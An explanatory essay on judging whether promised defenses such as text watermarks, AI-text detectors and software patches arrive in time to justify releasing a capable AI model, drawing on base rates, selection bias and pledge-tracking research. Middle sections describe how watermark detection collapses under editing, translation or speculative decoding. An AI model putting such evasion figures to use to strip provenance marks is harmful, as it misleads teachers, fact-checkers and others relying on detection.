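# Estimating from past cases whether promised technical countermeasures arrive on time

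## What is a promised countermeasure, and why does its arrival matter to a release decision?

A countermeasure is a technical defense meant to prevent, detect or limit a harmful use of technology. Examples include spam filters, detectors for machine-written text, watermarks hidden in generated images, and software patches that close security holes. A promised countermeasure is one that someone has publicly said will exist or will work, whether or not they gave a date.

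Promised countermeasures matter to AI developers who have to decide whether to release models that can do harm as well as good. How much harm a model does depends partly on the defenses the rest of the world has while people are using it, and some of those defenses may not exist yet when the developer decides. How much the developer can rely on a promised defense depends on how often similar promises have come true.

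### From threat model to release threshold

A threat model describes how a particular harm could come about: who would use the AI model, for what purpose, by which steps and against which defenses. Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines threat models more briefly as "the specific ways that models might pose threats". A developer uses its threat models to set a release threshold, the level of capability or estimated risk above which it withholds a model, restricts it, or releases it only with added safeguards.

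OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows the derivation most clearly. It starts from severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It then identifies capabilities that could lead to such harm in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in AI systems that improve AI, and sets levels for each area that tests can detect. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High level if, for example, it can automate an attack from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. One way to reach the Critical level is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment at the High level, and during development as well at the Critical level.

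A threshold of this sort is useful only to the extent that it is linked to the threat. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, a 2025 paper on testing AI models, recommends that developers justify why reaching a given level makes the threat more likely, and that they set the level before testing so that nobody argues about it after seeing the results.

OpenAI applied its rule to a real case in September 2026. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company announced that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. A general release would follow soon, according to Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, but only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features. OpenAI conceded that the restriction would also stop some legitimate work by businesses and agencies trying to repair their own systems. Holding a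 model back has a price, then, and this gives a developer a reason to count on defenses that are still on their way. (The 2025 framework is a dated example. OpenAI was already rewriting it in August 2026, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported.)

### How a future defense can raise the threshold

Every release threshold depends on an assumption about defenses. OpenAI fears Critical biological capabilities partly because of the "few available societal safeguards" against a new pathogen. With more safeguards, the same capability would be less dangerous. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, defines capability thresholds by how much a model adds to an attacker's existing tools, and anticipates that the thresholds will change as society's infrastructure adapts to AI.

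Projected hardening is the improvement in defenses that a threat model or release decision expects by a future date. An invented example shows what it does to a decision. Suppose a model would cause 100 units of expected harm with today's defenses, and the developer's limit is 30. The model fails. Now suppose that another company has promised a detector, and says that it will cut the harm by 80 percent. With the detector counted in full, the expected harm is

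100 × (1 − 0.80) = 20,

and the model passes. Nothing about the model has changed. It passes only if the detector arrives and works, and there is little room for disappointment, because any cut smaller than 70 percent leaves the harm above 30.

Assuming that the detector will arrive also raises the threshold for release. Without the detector, the limit allows models that would do up to 30 units of harm against today's defenses. If the detector is assumed to cut harm by 80 percent, the limit allows models that would do up to 150, since the cut would bring 150 down to 30. If the detector never comes, a model released at the new threshold does five times the harm that the limit allows.

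Written policies are mostly stricter than this. OpenAI's 2025 policy rules out deploying a model above the High threshold until the company has built sufficient safeguards. Risk management standards also call for a new assessment after mitigations are in place, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Anthropic's policy is a little looser. The company's periodic risk reports must list the mitigations it has already implemented, but they may also describe ones it plans "to implement shortly". Anthropic commits to following any such description or reporting noteworthy departures from it.

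These rules mainly concern safeguards that the developer controls. They leave more room for relying on projected hardening when others are responsible for the defense, as with patches that software makers must write and their customers must install. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders should find and fix weaknesses before offensive capabilities spread. This is a hope about what thousands of organizations will do, and OpenAI can help them but cannot make the repairs for them.

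### Will anyone build it, will people use it, and will it work?

People who say that a defense "is coming" often run three questions together. Somebody has to build the thing. The people whose systems need protection then have to use it. And it has to work, including against opponents who know about it and try to get around it. A yes to any one of these leaves the others open. The invented detector can fail its release decision in several ways, even when its makers keep part of their word:

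| What happens to the detector | Harm that remains | Within the limit of 30? |
|---|---:|---|
| It arrives on time, everyone uses it, and it works as promised | 20 | Yes |
| Nobody builds it | 100 | No |
| It works, but covers only half of the harmful use | 60 | No |
| Everyone uses it, but evasion reduces the cut in harm to 50 percent | 50 | No |
| It works fully, but arrives three months into a year of evenly spread harm | 40 | No |

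Only the second row describes a broken promise in the everyday sense. In the other rows, a company could truthfully announce that it had delivered a detector, but the release would still have been a mistake by the developer's own standard.

Treating these questions as one also makes people too confident. Suppose an expert gives a 90 percent chance that someone builds the detector in time, 90 percent that people use it widely once it exists, and 90 percent that it works once they do. Each step seems likely, but the chance of all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent.

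Software repair clearly shows the gap between building a countermeasure and using it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models an AI release as a game between a laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The defender must detect a flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it, while the attacker needs only a working exploit. Each round lasts about a week, and each step has a fixed probability of succeeding in any round, so a step with a probability of 0.25 takes four rounds on average.

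When both sides have Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the defender's probabilities are 0.31 for detection, 0.31 for writing the patch and 0.37 for testing it, and shipping takes one round. The expected time to a shipped patch is therefore

1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10 weeks.

The attacker detects flaws at the same rate and turns them into exploits with a probability of 0.26, so an exploit takes 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7 weeks. The defender's patch ships in week ten, but Landolt and colleagues assume it needs another nine weeks to reach every machine, based on an industry average of 63 days to fix a known flaw. Counting the software as safe when the patch ships would therefore be about two months too early.

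The order changes if the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its lower probabilities, 0.22 and 0.14, put the exploit at about 12 weeks, after the patch has shipped. This is the argument for a defender-first window, when selected defenders can use a model before the public can, as some did with Mythos Preview in Anthropic's Project Glasswing. The probabilities are rough, because Landolt and colleagues got them by asking a language model to play five security experts and estimate them from benchmark results. They illustrate the sequence of steps better than they predict how many weeks a real repair would take.

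### Judging a promise from the plan or from the record

A company that promises a detector usually has a plan for it, and the natural way to judge the promise is to examine the plan's method, team and remaining steps. Psychologists call this the inside view. The outside view starts from how similar efforts turned out. The distinction goes back to Kahneman and Tversky's *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), which called the two approaches "internal" and "external".

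The outside view compares a new case with a set of similar past cases, called a reference class. The share of cases in that class that had a given outcome is the base rate. In an invented example, if 12 of 40 comparable promises had produced a working defense by the stated date, the base rate of on-time arrival would be 30 percent.

The main reason to take the outside view is the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect one's own project to go as planned even when one knows that most similar projects ran late. Kahneman and Tversky attribute it to how people read plans. A building, for example, is finished on time only if no delivery is late, no strike breaks out, and the weather holds. Planners disregard each mishap because it is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large. If a plan depends on ten independent conditions, each 95 percent likely to hold, it has only about a 60 percent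 chance of success. They argue that adding a margin for delay seldom corrects the error, because the new estimate stays too close to the original. This matters for release decisions because the obvious response to a doubtful date is to add a few months.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, measured the effect in 37 university students who were close to finishing a thesis. On average, the students predicted that they would need 33.9 more days, but they took 55.5. Only 29.7 percent finished by the date they gave as their best estimate. About half missed even the date they predicted if everything went as badly as possible. The true delay was longer, because the 55.5-day average leaves out four students who had not handed in a thesis when the records stopped.

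Still, students who predicted a later date tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. A plan can therefore help identify which projects will take longest, even if it is wrong about how long they all take. Kahneman and Tversky's procedure starts from the average of the reference class and moves toward the expert's estimate only as far as such estimates have proved reliable. For example, books of a certain kind might sell 4,000 copies on average, while an editor expects a new one to sell 12,000. If the reliability of such guesses is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800. Kahneman and Tversky suggested this procedure as a way to improve practice, but had not tested it systematically.

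Kahneman and Tversky accept that some forecasts, such as the date of a cure for leukemia, have hardly any relevant past to draw on. A developer might say the same of a new kind of AI detector. Part of Kahneman and Tversky's answer is to choose a quantity that can be compared across different cases. Development projects in different technologies are hard to compare by cost, but much easier to compare by the percentage by which they overran their budgets. Similarly, a watermark and a software patch have little in common as engineering, but we can check whether each was in place by the promised date.

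The outside view can also be too pessimistic. In another experiment by Buehler and colleagues, observers predicting when other people would finish a task relied more on past experience and overestimated the time. A company with a product to sell also differs from a student writing a thesis. Buehler and colleagues note that backers of large public works may give optimistic forecasts on purpose to win approval, and a developer that wants to release a model could have a similar motive. A record of outcomes helps in either case, because it includes late defenses whether the forecast was an honest mistake or deliberately optimistic.

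For promised AI countermeasures, though, nobody appears to have published such a record, so there is no established base rate. Landolt and colleagues assign a probability to each step of a repair, but they do not count how many promised repairs came about. The thesis study supports a suspicion that promised dates will tend to be too early, but its 29.7 percent describes 37 students and cannot be used as the success rate of detectors or watermarks. Without a measured rate, any discount, meaning the reduction a developer applies to projected hardening before counting it, has to be based on cases collected and coded one by one. Whoever does that will need a fixed rule for when a defense counts as having arrived.

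## When has a countermeasure arrived?

Anyone counting arrivals has to choose which of four stages counts as arrival. A countermeasure is built when someone has tested a working version. It is available when its intended users can get it. It is widely used when it covers most of the activity it is supposed to protect, and effective when it still works against people who try to evade it.

The last two stages need numerical cut-offs. A scorer might, for instance, count a countermeasure as "widely used" if it covers at least half of the relevant text or software, and a detector as "effective" if it still catches at least half of its targets after a few minutes of evasion. Other cut-offs would be reasonable, but the scorer has to fix them before looking at outcomes. Otherwise it is easy to choose one that a favorite case just passes.

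Each promise also needs a written record. It should state who made the promise, when it was due, what performance was promised, and which products, places and users it covers. It should quote the promise exactly, because paraphrase tends to turn "we are working on it" into "we will do it". For each stage, it should give a date and the evidence. The evidence matters because a company's announcement is usually enough to show that a product is available, but the company's claims about how well the product resists attack are less reliable, since it is assessing its own work.

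### How a text watermark works

Watermarking of AI-written text is a good first case because one company's watermark stayed at the first stage for years. A language model writes one word at a time, and often several words would fit. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". The choice is normally random, but a watermark makes it depend on a secret key and the few preceding words. Readers see nothing unusual, while someone with the key can check whether the word choices fit it.

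*TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes the mathematics of the earliest scheme of this kind. The key and the preceding words give each candidate word a number R between 0 and 1. If the model gives a word probability p, the program computes R^(1/p) for that word, then picks the candidate with the highest result. Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 0.6 and an R of 0.5, while "grey" has a probability of 0.4 and an R of 0.7. The results are 0.5^(1/0.6) ≈ 0.32 and 0.7^(1/0.4) ≈ 0.41, so the program picks "grey". Over many different keys, it picks "grey" 40 percent of the time, the same as without a watermark.

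To test a text, the detector recomputes R for every word and adds up the scores −ln(1 − R). The average score per word is 1 in ordinary text and higher in watermarked text, because watermarking makes the model more likely to choose words with a high R. One word is not enough to detect the watermark, but the excess builds up over a long passage. When the next word is almost certain, as in a sum or a famous title, the model chooses it whatever its R is, so it provides very little evidence of a watermark.

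### From prototype to legal duty

Anthropic traces this family of methods to a 2022 proposal by Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had a text watermark but had not released it. Willison (2024), in *4th August 2024*, noted that working prototypes had existed for about two years. According to The Decoder, insiders put the detector's success rate at 99.9 percent given enough text. An internal survey had found that the watermark would put off a third of ChatGPT users.

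OpenAI then confirmed that the tool existed. It coped well with paraphrasing, the company wrote, but translation, rewriting with another model, or inserting and deleting special characters could defeat it. OpenAI called such evasion "trivial", as The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector* (2024) reported. (This was a different tool from the classifier, based on the text alone, that OpenAI had withdrawn in 2023.)

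Google went further in the same year. It put its own method, SynthID for text, into the Gemini app and website, published the code, and described the method in *Nature*, as The Decoder reported. The watermark had much the same limits: it survived cropping and some changed words, but Rudra noted in *Google's Watermark Tech to Detect AI-Generated Text is Now Open Source* that it was weaker on factual answers and did not survive translation or a complete rewrite.

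In July 2023, OpenAI and other companies made voluntary commitments on watermarking to the White House. These covered audio and visual content but not text, so OpenAI's long delay in releasing a text watermark did not breach them.

European law did create a duty for text. Under Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act, providers must mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can read and detect. The rule applied from 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December. In July 2026 Anthropic and about 190 others signed a code of practice on how to comply. The code's drafters settled on a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, because marking would harm the quality of very short texts, as Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, explains. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

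Both OpenAI and Anthropic had made public promises about text by the end of August. ACS, the Australian Computer Society, quoted OpenAI's and noted that the company had not yet explained how or when it would carry it out. The first part of the two records looks like this:

| Field | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Exact words | Plans to "expand provenance signals to all modalities including text" | "Future Claude models will generate text that contains a watermark" |
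| Date made | August 2026 | 14 August 2026 |
| Date due | None given | Launch of each new model; older models "over the coming months" |
| Promised performance | No figure | No figure; light editing "probably won't remove the watermark completely" |
| Scope | Text, with no region named | Claude's text worldwide, with fewer marks in code and factual passages |

OpenAI announced its text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026). The company had already started marking images and audio. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding product, Codex, would start marking text for eligible users in the EU over the following weeks. Business customers using OpenAI's API could turn the watermark on anywhere in the world. Only approved researchers and expert organizations could apply to use the detector, according to Rijo's *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after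 25% of words change* (2026).

The grace period for older systems ended on 2 December. From that day, a provider that fails to mark its output risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026), a Polish report published that day, also announced that the duty was in force. Neither source reports which providers complied. A legal deadline is a reason to expect a countermeasure, but recording its arrival still requires separate evidence that it is in place.

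There is some evidence that Anthropic's watermark has arrived. Its help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models whose text carries the watermark, including several from before August. The watermark may be unreliable in six of the older models if a customer changes certain settings that control how the model picks words. The evidence for OpenAI is weaker. On 6 November, a guide by Timewell (2026) still described the EU launch as under way, and OpenAI does not appear to have announced its completion since.

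### How much the detector catches

OpenAI reported its results at a target false-positive rate of 1 percent, meaning the detector should wrongly flag about one in a hundred unmarked passages. The detector found the watermark in about 80 percent of 200-token passages of psychology text and about 95 percent of 400-token passages. Detection rates for mathematics were "substantially lower", according to Rijo. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17 percent.

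At these rates, a teacher checking 1,000 short essays, 100 of them watermarked, would correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag 9 (1 percent of the other 900). If the students who submitted the watermarked essays had each changed a quarter of the words, the teacher would correctly flag only 17 and still wrongly flag 9. More than a third of the flagged essays would then belong to innocent students.

The size of the drop depends on the initial detection rate. Detection of edited psychology passages fell from 80 percent to 17 when the passages were 200 tokens long, and from 95 percent when they were 400. A record should therefore list the passage length, subject and kind of editing beside any such figure.

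Such a steep fall may look odd when three quarters of the words are still there. But the detector needs the preceding words to recompute each number, so one changed word also spoils the next few. A rough calculation shows the effect. Suppose the detector uses the three preceding tokens, as in an example by Sander and colleagues, and treat words and tokens as the same thing. A word then still carries the signal only if it and the three before it are unchanged. With a quarter of the words changed at random, the chance of that is

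0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32,

so about two thirds of the signal is gone. To catch 80 percent of passages at a 1 percent false-positive rate, the average marked passage has to score about 3.2 standard deviations above ordinary text. With 32 percent of the signal left, it scores only 1.0 above, while the bar for a positive result stays at 2.3. About 9 percent of passages would clear it. Starting from 95 percent detection, the same calculation gives about 14 percent. It assumes bell-shaped scores, and textGrain may use a different number of preceding words. Still, the results are near enough to 17 percent to suggest that the weakness comes from the method itself and not from an unlucky test.

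An outside test produced a better result for unedited text. Sander and colleagues, who work on a competing watermark at Meta, applied textGrain to an open model's answers to everyday questions. They detected the watermark in 89 percent of 200-token answers at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, a tenth of the rate in OpenAI's test. The two results do not contradict each other, because the tests used different models, questions and watermark strengths.

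The same experiment also shows that a watermark already in use can become much harder to detect because of an unrelated choice about how the provider runs its model. Many providers save time with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several words and the large model accepts or replaces them. With this method switched on, detection of textGrain fell from 89 to 67 percent, and detection of SynthID for text fell from 89 to 50 percent. OpenAI's procedure for speculative decoding raised detection of textGrain to 84 percent but made generation slightly less efficient.

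Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, study how well any detector could work after human editing. They assume that in a text of n tokens, the fraction of words that still carry the watermark shrinks as n^(−p), and the model's uncertainty about each next word shrinks as n^(−q). A larger p means heavier editing, and a larger q means more predictable text. With the basic form of textGrain, detection becomes reliable in long texts only if p + q < 1/2. For the earliest scheme, the condition is 2p + q < 1.

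These conditions are the same when q is 0 and differ more as text becomes more predictable. For a 10,000-token text with q = 0.4, the textGrain condition requires p below 0.1, so roughly 40 percent of the marks must survive (10,000^(−0.1) ≈ 0.40). The older scheme allows p up to 0.3, so about 6 percent would be enough. These percentages are only a guide, because the theorem describes what happens as texts grow without limit, but they suggest that OpenAI's newer watermark is somewhat less resistant to editing than the older scheme. In return, it leaves more randomness in the model's answers, so the same question does not keep producing the same text.

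### The verdict at three dates

OpenAI's watermark can now be scored against the four stages:

| Stage | End of 2024 | End of August 2026 | 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Available | No | No | Partly |
| Widely used | No | No | Not known |
| Effective against evasion | No | No | No |

Whether this technology has arrived depends on the definition of arrival, and three definitions give different but correct answers. If a working prototype is enough, it had arrived by 2024. If it must be available for use, it did not arrive until October 2026, some 26 months after the Wall Street Journal's report and about four years after the first prototypes. If a detector must catch at least half of its targets after a little evasion, it has still not arrived, because the rate is only 17 percent.

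Watermarking has only partly arrived, because a watermark protects people only if both the mark and the detector reach those who need them. OpenAI has made the mark available by default in one region and on request to its business customers, but schools and newspapers don't have open access to the detector. Anthropic marks text worldwide, but its detector is also restricted, in what Anthropic calls a private preview, to groups such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers. Each company's detector recognizes only that company's text, so anyone checking whether a passage came from any AI model needs access to several detectors, and even then cannot rule out a model that leaves no mark.

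Whether a countermeasure has arrived depends as much on the scope of the case as on the stage. Google's launch in 2024 is enough if the question is whether any major chatbot marks its text. But as of December 2026, most AI-written text probably still doesn't carry a mark that outsiders can check, since few people can use the detectors. A release decision usually depends on this broader question, because someone planning a disinformation campaign can choose whichever model suits them.

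OpenAI had a working watermarking tool but delayed releasing it, mainly because of doubts about evasion and about how its users would react. Then the law changed, and OpenAI and Anthropic both name the EU AI Act as their reason for marking text. The four years therefore don't measure how long it takes to develop a watermark.

### Promises without a clear date or condition

Few promises specify both a measure of success and a date, as in "a detector that catches 90 percent, by 1 June". OpenAI's promise of August 2026 had no date, so there was no deadline to judge it against. An undated promise should be checked at fixed intervals, the same for every case, such as 6, 12 and 24 months after the company made it. What OpenAI promised was partially available within about two months. Vague dates also need a fixed interval. Anthropic wrote in August that it would "soon" offer a way for programs to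 check text for the mark. If "soon" means six months, the promise is due in the middle of February 2027. As of 5 December, selected organizations have access but the general public does not. Wider access is therefore an unfinished case, meaning that its outcome is not known when the cases are counted, and it should be recorded as neither kept nor broken.

The record of a conditional promise should show both whether the promise was kept on its own terms and whether the countermeasure reached each stage. Article 50(2), for example, requires marking to be effective, robust and reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible". A provider might comply by doing everything feasible and still have a watermark that a student can remove in ten minutes. Only the second entry matters for a release decision, because a failed defense helps an attacker just as much when there was a good reason for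 the failure.

Companies also narrow their promises, sometimes without saying so. OpenAI named no region in its August statement, but at the October launch it made text marking a default only in the EU. It may be unfair to read the August statement as a worldwide promise, since OpenAI did not say it was one. It is safest to score the original words, note any ambiguity, and enter the narrower version as a new promise with its own date. If the scorer replaces the original wording with the narrower version, a company that delivers only part of what it promised can get full credit by accurately describing that part afterward.

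When a deadline is moved, the record should also keep both dates, and the rate of on-time arrival should use the first. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required providers to mark AI output from 2 August 2026, with no extra time for systems already on the market. An amendment in 2026 gave those systems until 2 December. Suppose one of them began marking its text on 15 November. It would have met the new deadline by about two weeks but missed the original by three and a half months. A developer who decided in 2025 to release a model, counting on these marks from August 2026, would have gone without them until mid-November, even though the provider had broken no law.

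## How can past cases be chosen without favoring failures or successes?

Most people who wonder whether promised defenses usually arrive will start with the cases they remember, and they remember some outcomes better than others. This leads to selection bias, the distortion that arises when a case's outcome affects its chance of being in the sample. Selection bias can push a base rate up or down, and scoring each case carefully by a fixed rule doesn't correct it.

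### How memory changes the rate

Notorious failures are easy to recall. Anyone who doubts that AI detection works can cite OpenAI's withdrawal of its text classifier in 2023. Working defenses attract much less attention. A spam filter keeps messages out of sight, so its users mostly notice it when it makes a mistake.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose companies made 100 promises and kept 60 of them. Someone drawing up a list from memory recalls each broken promise with a probability of 0.5, but each kept promise with a probability of only 0.1. On average, the list will hold

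60 × 0.1 = 6 successes and 40 × 0.5 = 20 failures.

The success rate on the list is 6/26, or 23 percent, although companies kept 60 percent of their promises. A longer list would not correct this, because out of 1,000 promises the same person would recall 60 successes and 200 failures, again a success rate of 23 percent.

The size of the error depends on the ratio between a success's probability of making the list and a failure's. The true odds of success are 60 to 40, or 1.5. A success is one fifth as likely as a failure to make the list, so the odds on the list are 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, which corresponds to a success rate of 0.3/1.3, or 23 percent. If both probabilities were 0.1, the list would be very short, but its success rate would be right on average.

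Vendors create the opposite bias, because they publish case studies when a filter performs well and have good reason to keep quiet when it disappoints customers. If a researcher takes cases from company announcements and the two probabilities are swapped, the list will hold 30 successes and 4 failures, a success rate of 88 percent. The measured success rate for the same 100 promises can therefore be very low or very high, depending on where the researcher found the cases.

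### Correcting the list with weights

A researcher who knew the two probabilities could undo the damage. The method is to weight each case by the inverse of its chance of being in the sample. A kept promise had a 0.1 chance of making the remembered list, so each one on it counts as 1/0.1 = 10 promises: itself and nine forgotten ones. Each broken promise counts as 1/0.5 = 2. The corrected rate is

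(6 × 10) / (6 × 10 + 20 × 2) = 60/100 = 60 percent.

The probabilities are rarely known. To find out what share of kept promises people remember, a researcher needs a complete list of promises, including the forgotten ones, and could calculate the rate directly from that list.

Guessing the probabilities is risky. If the researcher guessed that people remember kept promises with a probability of 0.2, each one on the list would count as 5, and the corrected rate would be 30/70, or 43 percent. A guess of 0.05 would give 120/160, or 75 percent. Large weights also magnify the effect of chance on which cases are recalled. The person making the list might easily have recalled three successes, or nine, instead of six. With the same 20 failures, even the right weights would then give 43 or 69 percent. Weighting also can't correct for a kind of case that never makes the list, such as a project that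 nobody outside the company heard about.

A complete list of promises from a small area can help a little. A researcher could collect every promise that one company made in one year, find what share of the kept promises and what share of the broken ones appear on the list of remembered cases, and use those shares to weight the other remembered cases. This assumes that people remember promises from other companies and years equally well, which is hard to check.

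### Promises that drop out of the count

Other cases are missing because the promises are too vague to score. If a company promises to "help people trust what they see online", it could later cite almost any product as proof that it had delivered, and a critic could dismiss the same product as irrelevant. Leaving such promises out is reasonable, but it may distort the rate, since a company that doubts it can deliver has a motive to be vague. Suppose 30 of 100 promises are too vague to score and companies kept 49 of the other 70. The rate among the scorable promises is 70 percent, but the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 49 percent, if companies broke every vague promise, to 79 percent, if they kept them all.

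Abandoned projects are harder to find because they leave few records. A team that gives up on a detector seldom announces it, and the page that promised the detector may disappear. The public would have known almost nothing about OpenAI's text watermark in 2024 if the Wall Street Journal had not reported on it. Prevention research has a similar problem with trials that find no benefit. *Promoting Learning from Null or Negative Results in Prevention Science Trials* describes seven common responses to such a result. The first is not to publish it, either because the researchers never submit a paper or because journal editors are not interested.

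Companies also tend to make the most public promises about the hardest problems. A software maker may fix routine flaws every month without promising the fixes in advance, but it will publicly promise a defense against a threat that worries people and has no good solution yet. Suppose 72 of 80 routine defenses and 6 of 20 hard ones arrive on time, for an overall rate of 78 percent. If companies publicly promise all 20 hard defenses but only 10 of the routine ones, 9 of which arrive on time, the rate among public promises is 15/30, or 50 percent.

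This 50 percent rate is correct for public promises, but it would be too low for defenses in general and too high for the hard ones, which arrive only 30 percent of the time. Even a complete sample can be the wrong one for a particular decision, so choosing which past cases to compare with a new one is a separate problem.

### Starting from the promises

The remedy for the other effects is to fix the list by when the promises were made, before looking at how they turned out. A case then enters the sample because somebody promised something, and its later success or failure cannot affect whether it is there. The procedure has five steps:

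1. Choose a source and a period. The source should date from before anyone knew the outcomes, such as every post on a company's safety blog in 2024. The period should be far enough in the past for most of the promises to have fallen due.
2. Take every promise in the source, including dull ones and ones that nobody has mentioned since.
3. Write the scoring rules, with a cut-off for each stage of arrival, before looking up any outcome.
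4. Have two people score each case without seeing each other's answers, and publish how often they agreed.
5. Report how many cases could not be scored, and how far they could move the rate.

The voluntary commitments AI companies made to the White House in 2023 are a ready-made list of this kind, and researchers have since scored them.

Bias can most easily return in the first step. It is better to start with the companies that were prominent at the beginning of the period than to work backward from the leading AI companies of 2026, which would leave out companies that have since failed, along with everything they promised. The researcher should also use archived copies of web pages where possible, since companies can edit or delete the originals.

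A researcher who follows the field closely cannot forget what happened to its best-known products. Someone who knows that OpenAI withdrew its classifier will find it hard to write a scoring rule without thinking of that case. A second scorer helps, especially one from outside the field, as does a rule that leaves little to judgment.

### What political scientists learned from election pledges

Political scientists have checked election promises in this way since at least the 1960s, using the manifestos that parties publish before anyone knows who will win. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) covers more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. The accepted manuscript (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2016) gives detailed counts for a smaller sample of 18,743 pledges from 54 campaigns, also in 12 countries.

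Researchers counted a statement as a pledge only if they could gather evidence on whether the promised action or outcome had happened. The strength of the language mattered less. "We support" was enough if the party clearly backed something specific, but "we will ensure that our government shows respect for families" did not count, because no evidence could show whether the party had done it. The same test would suit companies, which often write "we plan to" about definite products and use the stronger "we are committed to" without promising anything specific.

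Deciding what counts as a promise proved harder than deciding whether a party had kept it. Nine researchers separately marked the pledges in part of a 2008 Canadian manifesto. Together they found 99, and on average any two researchers agreed on 74 percent. This measure is strict because a statement marked by only one researcher counted against every pair, even pairs in which neither had marked it. Seven researchers then judged whether parties had fulfilled 40 pledges fully, partially or not at all, and pairs agreed 93 percent of the time. This test was easier because everyone received the same evidence from a specialist on the country concerned. Two people who each had to search for evidence about a detector would probably agree less often.

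In the manuscript's sample, parties that went on to govern at least partially fulfilled 5,044 of their 8,547 pledges, or 59 percent. The rate varied widely:

| Pledges made by | At least partially fulfilled | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| All governing parties | 5,044 of 8,547 | 59% |
| UK governing parties | 494 of 575 | 86% |
| Swedish single-party minority governments | 112 of 129 | 87% |
| Sweden's majority coalition | 92 of 135 | 68% |

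Parties that governed alone kept more of their pledges than parties in coalitions, which had to reach agreement with their partners. Research on political pledges can't show whether defenses that depend on several companies are also less likely to be delivered as promised.

These rates are much better than most voters would expect. Thomson and colleagues cite an international survey in which, in 31 of 33 countries, more people disagreed than agreed that elected members of parliament try to keep their promises. Yet people asked about a specific promise can often tell accurately whether politicians kept it, according to a 2017 summary of the project for the American Journal of Political Science. One possible explanation is that people judge single cases well but draw their general impression from a sample full of broken promises. But people may also distrust politicians for reasons that have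 little to do with pledges, and someone can try to keep a promise and fail.

The 59 percent includes 755 pledges to leave something as it was, of which parties at least partially fulfilled 671, or 89 percent. For pledges to change something, the rate is 4,373 of 7,792, or 56 percent. A count of countermeasures should also separate the two kinds, because a promise to keep an existing filter running is much easier to keep than a promise to build a new one. Counting partial fulfillment is also a generous standard. A tax cut of half the promised size still helps taxpayers, but a detector with half the promised accuracy may be useless for a release decision that had little room for error.

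A selection effect remains even here, because Thomson and colleagues left out governments that lasted less than 12 months. When a party writes its manifesto, nobody knows how long the government will last. Short-lived governments have less time to keep their pledges, so leaving them out probably raises the share of pledges kept somewhat. The equivalent for AI would be to leave out companies that closed within a year of making a promise.

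Many of the opposition parties' pledges also came true, including 45 percent in Germany, often because a governing party wanted the same thing. A release decision need not depend on who delivers a defense, so a register should record a countermeasure's arrival even if a rival of the company that promised it did the work.

### What changed when heart trials had to name their goals in advance

Even with a complete list of cases, people can still choose the measure of success afterward. Medical researchers have addressed this problem by registering trials, which means publicly stating what a trial will measure before the results are in. The most important measure is the primary outcome, which is used to judge whether the treatment succeeded.

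Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared large trials from before and after registration became standard. The trials tested drugs or dietary supplements against heart and blood vessel disease, with funding from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. To avoid relying on what journals had chosen to print, Kaplan and Irvin started from the government's records of grants made between 1970 and 2012, which list a trial whatever its result. They and the institute searched separately, to reduce the chance of missing any. The results of the 55 trials they analyzed were as follows:

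| Result on the primary outcome | Published before 2000, none registered in advance | Published in 2000 or later, all registered in advance |
|---|---:|---:|
| Significant benefit | 17 | 2 |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 25 |

The share of trials showing a benefit fell from 57 to 8 percent. One likely reason is that earlier investigators could measure many things and then emphasize whichever had improved. If a useless treatment has a 5 percent chance of looking good on any one measure, it has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, chance of looking good on at least one of ten unrelated measures.

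The registered trials offer some direct evidence for this. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. If investigators had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, 12 to 14 trials (48 to 56 percent) could have reported a success, depending on whether the twelve included the two that succeeded on their actual primary outcome. That is about the same rate as before 2000.

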